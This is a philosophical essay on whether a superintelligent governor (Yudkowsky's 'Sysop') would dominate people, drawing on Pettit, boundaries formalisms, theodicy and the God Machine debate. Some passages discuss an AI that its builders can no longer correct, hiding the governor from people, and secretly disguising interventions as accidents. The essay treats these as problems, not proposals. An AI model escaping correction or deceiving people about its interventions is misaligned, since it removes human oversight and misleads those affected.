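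Two smaller points in the definition also count against the Sysop. Pettit thinks interference must be knowing, so a governor that never thought about house fires hasn't interfered with a rescuer whose laser won't cut through a wall. A superintelligence could seldom use this excuse, because it would have foreseen most of the side effects of its rules. And since misrepresenting an option is a form of interference, Yudkowsky's idea of hiding the Sysop from people who dislike it would make things worse, much as the tutor's hidden control does in *Emile*. Not knowing about the Sysop wouldn't make them free either, since Pettit says that people who discover afterwards that they were in someone's power were unfree all along.

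### What if the governor can't change its rules?

A defender of the Sysop could also deny that it can change the environment "at will", perhaps because its good values would keep it from ever misusing its power. Pettit doesn't accept good values as a restraint. In a passage quoted by Simpson, he points out that someone who believes interference is wrong may still do it "out of weakness of will, out of malice". For him, only external checks count, except for inner obstacles that disable a person, such as a phobia of heights that leaves a man unable to chase anyone up a tower, whatever he decides.

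Friendliness might restrain an AI the way a conscience does, leaving it able to choose otherwise, or the way a phobia does, making it unable to meddle. Yudkowsky suggested the second when he wrote that a superintelligence with no wish to meddle would be as solid a safeguard as physics. Such an AI would lack the weakness and malice that Pettit worries about, and it might never think of meddling. But Yudkowsky also told Fehlinger that the AI would act as a Sysop only because it judged that to be best, and would stop if it came to judge otherwise. Although this flexibility was supposed to reassure Fehlinger, it makes the Sysop a master in Pettit's sense, because an AI that can reconsider its policy is still able to meddle.

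The defender could go further and imagine rules so deeply built in that neither the governor nor anyone else could ever alter them. The disagreement about arbitrary power matters here. On Lovett's view, such a governor seems to dominate nobody, since the rules constrain it completely, even if they are bad and the people under them had no say. On Pettit's early view, whether the governor dominates people depends on whether the rules force it to serve their interests.

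Pettit's later view is harder to apply. The governor has no discretion, but the people don't control it either. He does say that states don't dominate their citizens merely by existing, even though nobody can escape them anywhere on Earth, because no agent set up or maintains the worldwide system of states. It grew out of many uncoordinated actions. But somebody built the governor and chose its rules, and the builders had enormous uncontrolled power while they were choosing. It's only some comfort that they have given up that power, because people still have to live under the rules they chose, just as heirs have to live with a dead landowner's will that forbids them ever to sell the farm.

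Fixed rules may also leave much to judgement. Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only carry them out, such as a team of life-savers on a beach with a set plan for each kind of emergency. He says that such a team could still dominate the people on the beach, for example if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Applying the Sysop's rules would likewise require judging whether somebody had consented and whether a program was a person. A governor that couldn't change its rules but could decide what they meant would still have most of its power.

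### Domination without a master

If the rules ran by themselves and nobody had to interpret them, there would be no master on the republican account. Writers in the Marxist tradition, and some republicans influenced by it, think people can still be dominated without a master.

Writers who think structures can dominate people usually give the market as an example. A factory owner may want to pay higher wages but could go bankrupt if other owners don't do the same. The workers depend on the owner, and the owner depends on prices. Those prices come from the decisions of millions of people, and everyone has to obey them even though nobody is in charge. Pettit cites William Clare Roberts and Alex Gourevitch as holding this view.

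He accepts part of this. Poverty, sexist norms and one-sided labour laws can more or less guarantee that some people end up at the mercy of others, which he calls structural domination. But the domination still comes from agents whom the structure has put in a strong position, such as employers.

Something similar could happen under the Sysop. If people could sell their shares of the Solar System, some presumably would, and after a few centuries they might depend on those who had kept theirs. The Sysop would stop an owner from hitting anyone, but it would also enforce the owner's right to turn people away.

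Pettit rejects the stronger complaint that impersonal forces dominate people simply because people haven't taken charge of them, though he doesn't claim that Roberts or Gourevitch clearly endorses it. He finds the complaint "quite implausible" because it would mean that people ought to regulate unplanned changes in their language, as the Académie française does.

Language is a rather harmless example, though, because a change in a word's meaning doesn't leave people hungry as a market collapse does. Someone who thinks that impersonal systems can dominate could restrict the claim to systems that do serious damage and that people could change by acting together. Pettit is already close to this in practice. He thinks that if a new machine makes workers' skills worthless and the state could help them but doesn't, they have a complaint against the state, even though nobody is to blame for the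 machine. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether to use the word "domination".

A permanently fixed environment is worse than a market in one respect. A government can regulate a market, insure people against it or abolish parts of it, but it could not change the rules of a fixed environment. If Hayek's religious sect had built its Sunday rule permanently into matter, there would be no one to complain to, not even the sect. Someone who argues that the governor is not a master because its rules are unalterable therefore avoids the republican complaint but invites the Marxist one. Fixing the rules could still be worthwhile if they were very few and very good.

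### Can an AI be a master?

All of this assumes that an AI can have a will. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms don't have wills and so can't be dominating agents. They also argue that algorithms leave officials less discretion in applying the law, and that hunger and hurt pride don't affect a program's decisions. But they attach conditions. For example, if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, or the program may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

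Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media, and the companies that run them, already dominate their users. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he worries that ring advertisements will appear on other screens and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison seems wrong because nobody at the advertising company is threatening the man or knows that he means to propose, so he is more like someone who takes an umbrella because it might rain.

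Another of Hamilton's examples is much better. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI tried to end the campaign by blocking his access to the service. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable. But the company acted against a candidate in an election by making a tool stop working, without ordering anybody to withdraw. People at OpenAI clearly had the power here, since they made the decision and the voters had no way to overrule them.

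It makes sense to look for the people behind software like this, but with a superintelligence it is much harder to maintain that no will is involved. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its own representation of those circumstances. He uses this definition to explain how a local council can dominate residents even though it isn't a human being. He adds that agents have power over others only if they know they have the means to interfere. The Sysop would easily meet both conditions. Even the mindless system in Worley's "Unix" version might count as an agent, since the definition doesn't mention consciousness, though it is less clear what it would mean for such a system to know its own power.

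The view that only people can dominate also has a strange consequence. Suppose the builders of a Sysop can reprogram it, which makes them the masters of everyone in the Solar System. One day they lose that ability, and the AI carries on according to its own judgement. On this view, everyone becomes free that day, even though they can't do anything they couldn't do the day before and nobody can correct the AI any more.

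The philosopher Niko Kolodny's theory of inferiority is probably the best philosophical support available for Yudkowsky's suspicion that people dislike the Sysop because they picture a person in charge. According to Pettit's 2026 reply, Kolodny thinks the main thing people have reason to resent is inferiority, meaning that they rank below another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, only a human individual can be someone's superior, so it is a kind of category mistake to say that a citizen ranks below the state, but a citizen may rank below the officials who run it. By the same reasoning, nobody could be inferior to a Sysop, although everyone might be inferior to a team of programmers who controlled one.

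Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, he argues, Torvald would only need to be entirely well-meaning and perhaps regret his power, and nobody would need to change the law. Pettit thinks that people in Nora's position, or a slave's, mind being vulnerable more than being looked down on. Slavery surely involved both wrongs, while rule by the Sysop would involve only vulnerability. Its subjects wouldn't have to bow to another human being, but if its judgement failed, they would be as helpless as a slave whose master had stopped being kind.

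## Could the rules be simple and fixed enough to work like laws of nature?

A failure of the governor's judgement would matter less if the governor had settled its rules beforehand and had little left to judge. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in *Free to Optimize* (2009), eight years after describing the Sysop. He argued that a superintelligence could help people without running their lives by giving them "a world that works on improved rules", stable and simple enough for them to understand and exploit, and otherwise leaving them alone.

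Yudkowsky came to the idea through the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had thought this silly, since no engineer has to copy an earlier engineer's bridge, until he learned the usual reason for it, which is that people can make contracts and plans only if they know how courts will decide. Hayek valued known laws for the same reason. Gravity is even more dependable. Because it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, people don't pray to it and have learned to use it for their own purposes. Yudkowsky thought that if anything like a god existed, people would start praying to it instead.

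### The guaranteed million

He worried about help so strong that a person's own choices stop affecting the result. In his example, an AI acts to ensure that someone ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750 by themselves, so it gives them $250. That is only 0.025% of the total, but the AI would have given them the whole million if it had predicted that they would do nothing.

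Let e be the person's earnings, and suppose the AI always predicts them correctly. With the top-up, the person's total is T(e) = max(e, 1,000,000). Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives everyone a flat million, so the total is F(e) = 1,000,000 + e.

| Earnings | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
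| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

The slope of each function is how much one more dollar of earnings adds to the total. The top-up has a slope of 0 below a million dollars and 1 above, while the flat gift has a slope of 1 everywhere. In Yudkowsky's example, the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, yet he thinks it interferes less, because every dollar the person earns still adds a dollar to their total.

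Once the top-up AI has handed over $250 and gone away, the person's total is e + 250, which also has a slope of 1, and anyone who stops working will have only $250. This calculation holds the gift fixed, while the earlier calculation holds the AI's policy fixed, and both are correct. Yudkowsky sides with holding the policy fixed, for the same reason that he has a firm view on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor that rewards people in advance for the choice it expects them to make. A commenter under the essay said more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard.

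Yudkowsky accepts an odd consequence of this. Suppose an AI gives a flat million only because it has worked out that this will bring the person's total to exactly $1,999,750, the sum it wanted. If the person were going to earn less, the AI would give more, so the slope is back to 0. But the person's bank statement looks the same as before, so nobody could tell from the money which kind of AI they were dealing with.

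Yudkowsky also considers and rejects lying to people about how much help they can expect so that they keep trying. He says that people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, and that a friendly AI should respect that wish. This answer is better than the invisible interface he suggested in 2001.

A guarantee that no house will ever burn works like the top-up, because the house survives whether the laser's owner is careful or drunk, and whether or not the neighbour keeps a fire extinguisher. Making walls more resistant to heat is closer to the flat gift, because everybody is safer and care still makes a difference. For the worst harms, though, most people would welcome a slope of 0, since the victim of an attempted murder gains nothing from the attacker's efforts affecting the result.

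### Three drafts of a rule against the laser

Another commenter doubted that improved rules could be simple. People want protection from things like injury, which are easy to recognise but very hard to describe in terms of physics, so the rules might "effectively require intelligence". If so, people would be living under an alien mind and mistaking it for a law of nature. Someone else suggested that the new world should "just plug the most important holes", and listed accidental death, illness, justice and asteroids, the last of which might need only a fairly short rule.

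In the laser example, a simple rule would block some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. Suppose no beam may deliver more than 1,000 watts per square metre to a house, which is about the strength of bright sunlight. Owners can easily learn this limit, and it would stop the laser from burning through the wall. But it would also stop a decorator whom the neighbour had hired to strip paint with a laser, and it would allow a weak infrared beam aimed at somebody looking out of the window. That beam can permanently damage the eye, which focuses a laser onto a much smaller spot than it does sunlight.

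The limit on each beam also doesn't stop people from combining beams. If a hundred people each aim a permitted beam at the same spot on the wall, that spot receives 100,000 watts per square metre, enough to set wood alight in seconds. The governor could cap the total instead, but then the last person to switch on would have their beam fail, and they may know nothing about the others.

*SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents on harms of this kind. An agent works through a series of screens, and neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful by itself. The agent can recognize the harm only by combining a fact about a person with a fact about an object. For example, ordering a cake with nuts seems harmless until the agent connects it with a guest's allergy. The test's definition of harm looks mathematical, but it counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge it so, which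 leaves the difficult judgment to a person.

A second draft would forbid any beam from damaging a house unless the owner agrees. The decorator can now work. But the rule would also allow the beam if the owner agrees to a demolition while a tenant is asleep inside, or agrees because somebody has threatened him. If the house is on fire and the owner is on a plane, the rescuers' laser won't cut the wall. The governor could presume that any owner would agree to a rescue, and it would nearly always be right, but it would then be acting on its own guess about what the owner wants.

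The rescue suggests a draft rule that no beam may fire if the governor expects more injury to people from firing than from not firing. Suppose each of four trapped people has a 50% chance of dying if nobody cuts the wall and a 10% chance if somebody does, and the cutting has a 5% chance of killing a bystander. The expected number of deaths is 2 without the laser and 0.45 with it, so the laser fires.

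This draft permits burning down an empty holiday home, since nobody gets hurt. It also blocks many harmless shots. If the governor estimates a 1% chance that somebody is sleeping in an old shed, it will stop everyone who wants to use such a shed for target practice, even though the shed will be empty 99 times out of 100.

Comparing firing with not firing has a further problem when two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a fatal beam. If either had held back, the victim would have died anyway, so neither shot makes the victim worse off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out two definitions of harm. On the counterfactual definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, so the governor would allow both shots. On the causal definition, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm, so the governor would block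 both, provided it has a good account of what a cause is.

Each repair requires the governor to know more, first about the strength of a beam, then about people's wishes, and then about the likely future. The laser is still one of the easier cases, because something physical has to happen to the house.

No physical feature marks a statement as a lie, since the same sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another. A ban on false statements would block novels and miss someone who misleads people by telling only selected truths. A ban on deceiving people without their consent would rule out surprise parties, because asking for consent gives the surprise away.

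Economic ruin is hard for a different reason. People often cause it innocently. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may cost the old baker more than an arsonist would. The old baker didn't agree to this, so a rule based on consent would forbid the new shop, and so would a rule against causing large losses. A rule against only theft and fraud would permit a rich company to sell bread below cost until every other baker had closed.

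A governor that works by making harmful acts fail can't prevent neglect, because there is no act to block. If a parent stops feeding a child, the governor would have to supply the food itself or make the parent do so.

### Can a complicated rule still be easy to use?

A reply under Yudkowsky's essay says that humans need to be able to understand the rules, but not the process that produces them. The way judges decide cases is far more complicated than anything in the equations of electromagnetism, but people can still predict judges fairly well because their own minds work in much the same way. The commenter who had raised the objection accepted this.

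The reply works well for ordinary cases. Nobody needs a definition of injury to predict that a governor will stop an attempt to burn down an occupied house. People could even find uses for the injury rule, as they have for gravity. A rescue team could try to fire a laser at a collapsed building, and if it didn't fire, they would know that someone was probably alive behind the wall.

But people also need to predict borderline cases, and the comments are less encouraging about those. One commenter thought a fair tax code would fit on about a page. Others asked how that page would define income, and pointed out that even a single popular tax credit takes several pages. Another argued that no law can be both unambiguous and understandable to ordinary people.

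Yudkowsky thought that existing law failed badly by his standard, and suggested a constitutional limit on its length, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping normally. Someone reading 250 words a minute for fifteen hours a day could read nearly seven million words in that time, so the limit would still allow far more to remember than a law of nature such as gravity.

### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

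If someone could define harm using only cause and effect, the governor might be able to apply one short rule to everything. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) gave mathematics that others have used for this purpose. By boundaries he means things like a cell membrane, a person's skin or a yard fence. He hoped they would be more objective than preferences, and so easier for very different beings to agree on.

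Critch divides the world into four parts: the inside of a living thing (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and the environment (E). Actions and perceptions make up the boundary. In the ideal case, the environment affects the inside only through perceptions, and the inside affects the environment only through actions. Statisticians call this kind of boundary a Markov blanket.

Real boundaries leak, and Critch calls inward leakage "infiltration". It is the information that the environment (E) provides about a creature's next inner state (V′) and action (A′), beyond what its present inner state (V), action (A) and perceptions (P) already provide. This is written I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

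*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023) proposes defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, which would include murder and mind control. Infiltration is information that gets inside a person without coming through the senses. Suppose somebody tosses a coin out of sight and secretly drugs a sleeping man if it lands heads. The result determines what happens inside him, but his senses don't reveal it, so the infiltration is one bit. If he had been awake, watched the coin and taken the drug himself because of what he saw, the information would have come in through his eyes, and the infiltration would be zero.

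Unlike the rule about beam power, the measure distinguishes between affecting people through their own decisions and bypassing those decisions. But it doesn't measure damage. The coin-tosser causes one bit of infiltration whether the syringe contains poison or salt water. And if he always injects the man, without tossing a coin, the figure drops to zero because there is no uncertainty to resolve.

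David Dalrymple, another AI researcher, wanted to use boundaries in a proposal much like the Sysop. Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes Dalrymple's 2022 description of a "night watchman", a single superintelligence that guarantees everybody a basic level of security and does nothing more. Its score would depend on the worst violation of any citizen's boundary and on any citizen's lack of basic natural resources. One difficulty with scoring by the worst case is that, if violations run from 0 down to −10, the watchman would prefer a million people at −9 to one person at −10. Eric Neyman independently arrived at a similar idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025).

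In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple agreed that boundaries wouldn't be enough and that the AI would need separate instructions about such things as clean air and water. He also noted that an AI that protected boundaries too strictly would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even if the patient wanted the operation. He wanted what he called boundary protocols, by which people could agree to a crossing, but he didn't yet know how to work out the mathematics. Critch's example of a peaceful crossing is two single-celled organisms that both open their membranes to exchange DNA, but agreement is probably easier to define for them than for a frightened patient.

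Other problems from the laser drafts also return. A comment under the 2024 exchange asks how much of a toxin one person may put into another before it becomes a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. Neglect is a harder problem. A comment on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops. Everyone starves, although no one's boundary has been crossed. A reply suggests that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the definition was meant to work without ideas like promises and theft.

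The governor would also have to find the boundaries. A person moves around and replaces the matter in their body, so the variables that make up their Markov blanket keep changing. One objection in the discussion of Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) is that anyone who knows which variables form the blanket must already know where the person is. Demski later withdrew the claim in his title, but the problem of finding agents in raw data remained unsolved. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke was still looking for a method that would work without specifying in advance what an agent is.

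By then the best-funded work connected with the idea had shifted away from it. Dalrymple had gone on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he was turning the programme towards general tools for proving that software and other systems behave correctly. His leading idea for a demonstration was a provably secure firewall. He has since become a technical adviser to the programme.

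In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, his successor, Nora Ammann, doesn't define harm by boundaries. One of her example safety requirements is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This closely resembles the laser rule about expected injury and leaves open which outcomes are harmful. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about that and how much risk they will accept.

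Interest seems to have declined on the forum where much of the discussion took place. *Boundaries / Membranes*, an index of posts there, lists more than thirty from 2023 and 2024, one from 2025, and none from 2026 as of August. People may have stopped using the label before they stopped working on the problem.

### Would a good God use general laws?

Theologians argued about a similar choice long before anyone thought of a superintelligence. They asked why an all-powerful and good God doesn't stop each harm as it arises, since he presumably could.

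The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche argued in his *Treatise on Nature and Grace* (1680) that God acts by simple general laws. Rain falls on the sea as well as on fields that need it, because it follows the laws of motion. A stone dropped on a passer-by falls at the same speed whether the passer-by is pious or wicked. Malebranche thought God could have made a world with fewer such misfortunes, but only with more complicated laws. He considered simple means worthier of God's wisdom.

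Elegance is a poor reason for simple rules when the governor's purpose is to benefit people. A farmer whose crop has failed does not benefit from the elegance of the laws that ruined it. Yudkowsky's reason is better because it concerns the people who have to live by the rules.

Malebranche's critic Antoine Arnauld raised a difficulty for both of them by arguing that God wills each particular event, even one that follows a general law. If he was right, stable rules don't make a governor impersonal when it foresees everything that will happen under them. A superintelligence could compare a thousand sets of simple rules, work out how each person's life would go under each set, and pick the one that gave the results it wanted. It would then resemble the AI that gave a flat million to produce a total of exactly $1,999,750. To avoid this, the governor would have to choose its rules without considering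 how they would affect particular people.

David Hume attacked the case for general laws in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), through a sceptical character called Philo. Philo grants essentially Yudkowsky's premise, that nobody could plan anything if God constantly interrupted the course of nature. But he points out that much of nature is already unpredictable to people, such as the weather at sea or who will fall ill, so God could intervene there without spoiling anyone's plans or even being noticed. A fleet with a good purpose could always have a fair wind. A slightly higher wave could have drowned Julius Caesar, and a small change to Caligula's brain in infancy could have made him a good emperor. Philo allows that God may have good reasons not to do such things, but says nobody knows what they are.

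A governor could follow Philo's advice with the laser. Suppose lasers fail by accident 1% of the time, and one shot in 100,000 is an attack. If the governor made every attack fail and disguised each failure as an accident, the overall failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.001%. Someone would have to record hundreds of millions of shots to notice the difference.

People would catch on much sooner if they looked only at attacks. The chance of three attacks in a row failing by accident is one in a million, so even an attacker who tried only a few times would become suspicious. A governor could hide a rare intervention, such as Philo's wave drowning one Caesar, but people would soon see a pattern if it drowned every tyrant or prevented every attack.

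Philo still shows that predictability alone is not enough reason to reject meddling. A few secret interventions would leave people's plans intact and might save many lives. Someone who objects to them has to rely on Yudkowsky's other argument, that people want their lives to really depend on what they do. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it is a lot to expect Caligula's victims to suffer for it.

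### When does applying a rule require a will?

Judging a case doesn't always mean exercising power over someone. A thermostat detects whether a room is cold, and nobody feels ruled by it. Whether anyone is standing behind a wall is also a question of fact. The governor might get it wrong, but another governor with the same information should give the same answer, whatever it thought of the laser's owner.

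Facts alone can't settle whether a frightened tenant's "yes" counts as consent, or how much risk a stranger should have to bear, as with Bone's particle accelerator. When a governor settles such questions, the person it stops is subject to its decision much as they would be to a guard's. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* had the same worry about governments. He was almost certain he would rather have a fixed unemployment payment for a fixed number of weeks than an official who decided how much he deserved or tried to improve him.

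The principle that courts follow earlier decisions offers a partial solution. Somebody has to exercise judgement when a new kind of case comes up, but if the governor publishes its answer and sticks to it, the answer becomes a rule for the next person. People would then be subject to the governor's will mostly in new cases, which should become rarer over time. The drawback is that a bad answer binds everyone who comes later. Another commenter complained that the legal system had chosen to repeat its mistakes consistently rather than correct them.

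How much this helps depends on the harm. For the laser, once someone has decided how much risk to allow and whose consent counts, most of the remaining questions are factual, and a governor could apply the rule almost as impersonally as gravity. But people keep inventing new ways to mislead and outdo one another, so a governor that tried to prevent lies and economic ruin would keep facing new cases and having to make decisions about people.

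## Is anything lost when people cannot do wrong?

Some philosophers and theologians think freedom includes the power to do wrong. They think people would therefore lose something if a governor made it impossible to burn down houses, even if the rule were good and applied as impersonally as gravity.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, defended this view in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), a book about why a good and almighty God permits suffering. In the chapter "Divine Omnipotence", he imagines a world in which God corrects every abuse of free will as it happens. A wooden beam would become "soft as grass" when used as a weapon, and the air wouldn't carry lies or insults. Wrong actions would be impossible, so "freedom of the will would be void". Taken to its logical conclusion, the principle would rule out evil thoughts too, because nobody's brain could form them.

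Part of Lewis's case concerns the world people share more than their sins. He thinks two minds can meet only through some neutral material that belongs to neither, as people talk by making waves in the air. If matter changed to suit one person's every wish, nobody else could act in that world or even signal that they were there. Matter therefore needs a fixed nature, and wood hard enough to build with is also hard enough to hit a neighbour with. Lewis accepts that God can suspend the rules now and then, just as a chess player can give away a castle or let an opponent take back a careless move and still have a game. But there is no game if the opponent can take back every move and remove any piece that stands in the way.

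This argument works against a world that keeps adjusting to people's wishes, but a beam that softens could be as predictable as one that stays hard. If every beam softened when it was about to hit someone's head, builders would learn this, as they learn that wet timber rots, and would keep putting up roofs. Chess already has a similar rule. Players may not expose their own king to capture, and a chess program rejects any move that does, but players still have plenty of choices.

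Lewis's conclusion about free will is weaker. A man who swings a beam at his neighbour and finds it soft has still freely decided to kill him, and his will is just as wicked. Free will disappears only at Lewis's last step, where the brain can't form the thought. Lewis presents this step as an extension of the earlier ones, but it differs from softening the beam because it prevents the choice itself and not just the result.

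Lewis could reply that nobody can seriously try to do what they know to be impossible. After a few years of soft beams, swinging one at someone would be a rude gesture rather than attempted murder, so people would also lose the choice to murder in this way. That is true, but the man could still cheat his neighbour, abandon him when he was ill or turn his friends against him. People would lose all moral choice only if the governor blocked every wrong.

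### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson described a machine that acts on people's will. They had already argued that humanity should look for biomedical ways to make people more moral, because science was making it easier for a few people to kill millions. They thought any safe and effective method should be compulsory.

*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes a thought experiment called the "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mental state of every person and can change any of them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the whole thing, without their noticing. The machine leaves petty theft alone, because interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself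 and only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made people unable to fall and still left them free. People often know what is good and don't do it, and Harris locates freedom in this gap between knowing and doing. He writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He favours making people better by bringing up children well, educating them and teaching them to put themselves in other people's shoes. These methods give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it.

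Harris thinks that virtue and autonomy both depend on the freedom to fall, meaning the freedom to do wrong, but *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) finds him inconsistent about why this freedom matters. His claims about virtue and autonomy need separate answers.

On virtue, Persson and Savulescu borrow an example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced that decision if she had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to operate. She reasoned as she would have without it, so she seems to deserve as much praise. Most people never come close to deciding to torture anyone, so their decency would still be their own under the God Machine.

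Harris objects that this conflicts with the principle that someone ought to do something only if they can do it. Persson and Savulescu answer that the woman ought to do the right thing and can do it, even though she could not have done anything else.

Frankfurt's example is convincing for people whom the machine never touches. Those whose minds it changes deserve no credit, but without the machine they would have gone ahead and deserved none either. The difficult cases are those in which no one can tell whether the machine intervened. A father might meet the man who killed his daughter, take out a knife and then walk away. In the world as it is, he has learned something about himself and earned some praise, though hardly anyone expects praise for not committing murder. Under the God Machine, neither he nor his friends could tell whether he had mastered his anger or the machine had removed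 it. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises a similar problem, that people seem unable to give warranted praise to themselves or others for abstaining from grossly immoral acts.

In the dispute about autonomy, Persson and Savulescu say that someone who decides to stay in a room without knowing the door is locked stays freely. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that the person still isn't free to leave. In one of his examples, a woman is proud of her passport but doesn't know that the authorities have cancelled it. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers in case they want to end their lives, and the God Machine secretly replaces the drugs with sugar pills. Harris thinks they have all lost something, even if the woman never travels and the patients die naturally.

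Both sides are right, because acting freely and having alternatives are different things. Harris's examples show that people can lose a freedom they never try to use, as Kramer's definition also implies. But the options in Harris's examples are worth having. A passport lets someone escape a bad government, and the pills give patients some control over their deaths. It would be strange to take comfort in an unused power to torture people. Persson and Savulescu think whatever is good about such a freedom is "vanishingly small" compared with the harm to the victims.

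Killing is less clear-cut than torture. Harris quotes Cassius in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who says that no tyranny can hold him because he can always kill himself. But Cassius goes on to help assassinate Caesar, and a God Machine that prevented murder would have changed his mind. Tyrants may hold back because they know their subjects can kill them, even if nobody tries. The machine would also stop a tyrant's murderers and torturers, so his subjects might still be better off. But a ruler who relied on censorship and long prison sentences would be quite safe.

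### Who controls the machine?

Robert Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, thinks the argument about alternatives misses the political side of freedom. He worries that some people would have power over others, and compares the God Machine to Pettit's kind slave-owner. The techniques that stop a murder could also be used to control people's motives in general, so the machine dominates everyone, including those it never interferes with. Sparrow concludes that taking away people's freedom to fall takes away their freedom altogether. "Altogether" is too strong if domination comes in degrees, but power over every thought must be close to complete domination.

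Sparrow also denies that altering people's minds is just a quicker form of moral education. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that teachers address their pupils as people who could disagree. A teacher must be able to justify a lesson, and a pupil with a good enough counterargument could change the teacher's mind. Someone who adjusts another person's brain treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the adjustment works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if the lesson and the adjustment leave the brain in exactly the same state.

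Persson and Savulescu compare the machine to the law. Laws restrict people too, but nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. They concede that the machine goes further, because people can break a law, but they think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies the added restriction.

They also suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine blocks. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the forbidden list for good, and others would always be allowed. If members of the assembly were about to decide to change either of these permanent lists, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. (The president actually appointed him chancellor, though his party was the largest in parliament.)

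The safeguard against a bad assembly makes the review much less reassuring, because the machine could change a member's mind during a debate without anyone noticing. If it had started blocking the wrong things, members who objected and then dropped their objections could never be sure they had done so for their own reasons.

Persson and Savulescu find it odd that people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God are so provoked by the machine. God sees every thought and could block any decision, but he lets children suffer torture, whereas the machine would prevent it. Sparrow's argument has an awkward implication here, since a God who never used his power would still have it and so would dominate everyone. (Believers do, after all, call him Lord.)

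Both sides accept some self-imposed limits. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, argue that restricting the freedom to act wrongly most plausibly preserves autonomy when two conditions hold:

- the person freely chooses the treatment;
- the treatment weakens a desire that was itself limiting the person's autonomy.

A man who hates his own violent rages and asks for a drug to calm them meets both conditions. Sparrow points out that Ulysses could have resisted the Sirens by getting too drunk to reach the helm. He agrees that people may do this to themselves, but the God Machine acts on people whether or not they have asked.

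Sparrow also has a more practical worry. If people can't be trusted with the technology they already have, it's hard to see why anyone should trust them with technology that prevents wrongdoing. Authoritarian governments would rather have docile citizens than good ones, and docility is probably easier to produce. A society could use such technology safely only if it already had strong democratic institutions and citizens who respected one another's rights, and a society like that might not need the technology.

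### Stopping the decision or stopping the result

The God Machine would stop the laser's owner from deciding to burn down the house, whereas a Sysop would let the owner decide, aim and press the button, but the laser would fail. The article on the parity principle notes that people may keep their immoral motives if an intervention only stops them from acting. Sparrow gives the example of a sedative gas that stops an attacker halfway through an assault. Hardly anyone would say that the gas improves him morally.

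Anyone who shares Harris's concern for virtue should therefore prefer the Sysop. An owner who presses the button has fallen, in Milton's sense, even if the house is undamaged. He can feel ashamed, and neighbours who find out can blame him. The father with the knife would know that he had put it away himself. Sparrow's complaint about treating people as objects is also much weaker here, because the Sysop changes what matter does and leaves people to make their own decisions.

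Harris's argument about lost options applies to both systems, as does the charge of domination. The passport and the sugar pills are better examples of a Sysop, because the traveller and the patients could still make their decisions but not carry them out. Border guards would turn the traveller back, and the patients would swallow their pills and wake up the next morning.

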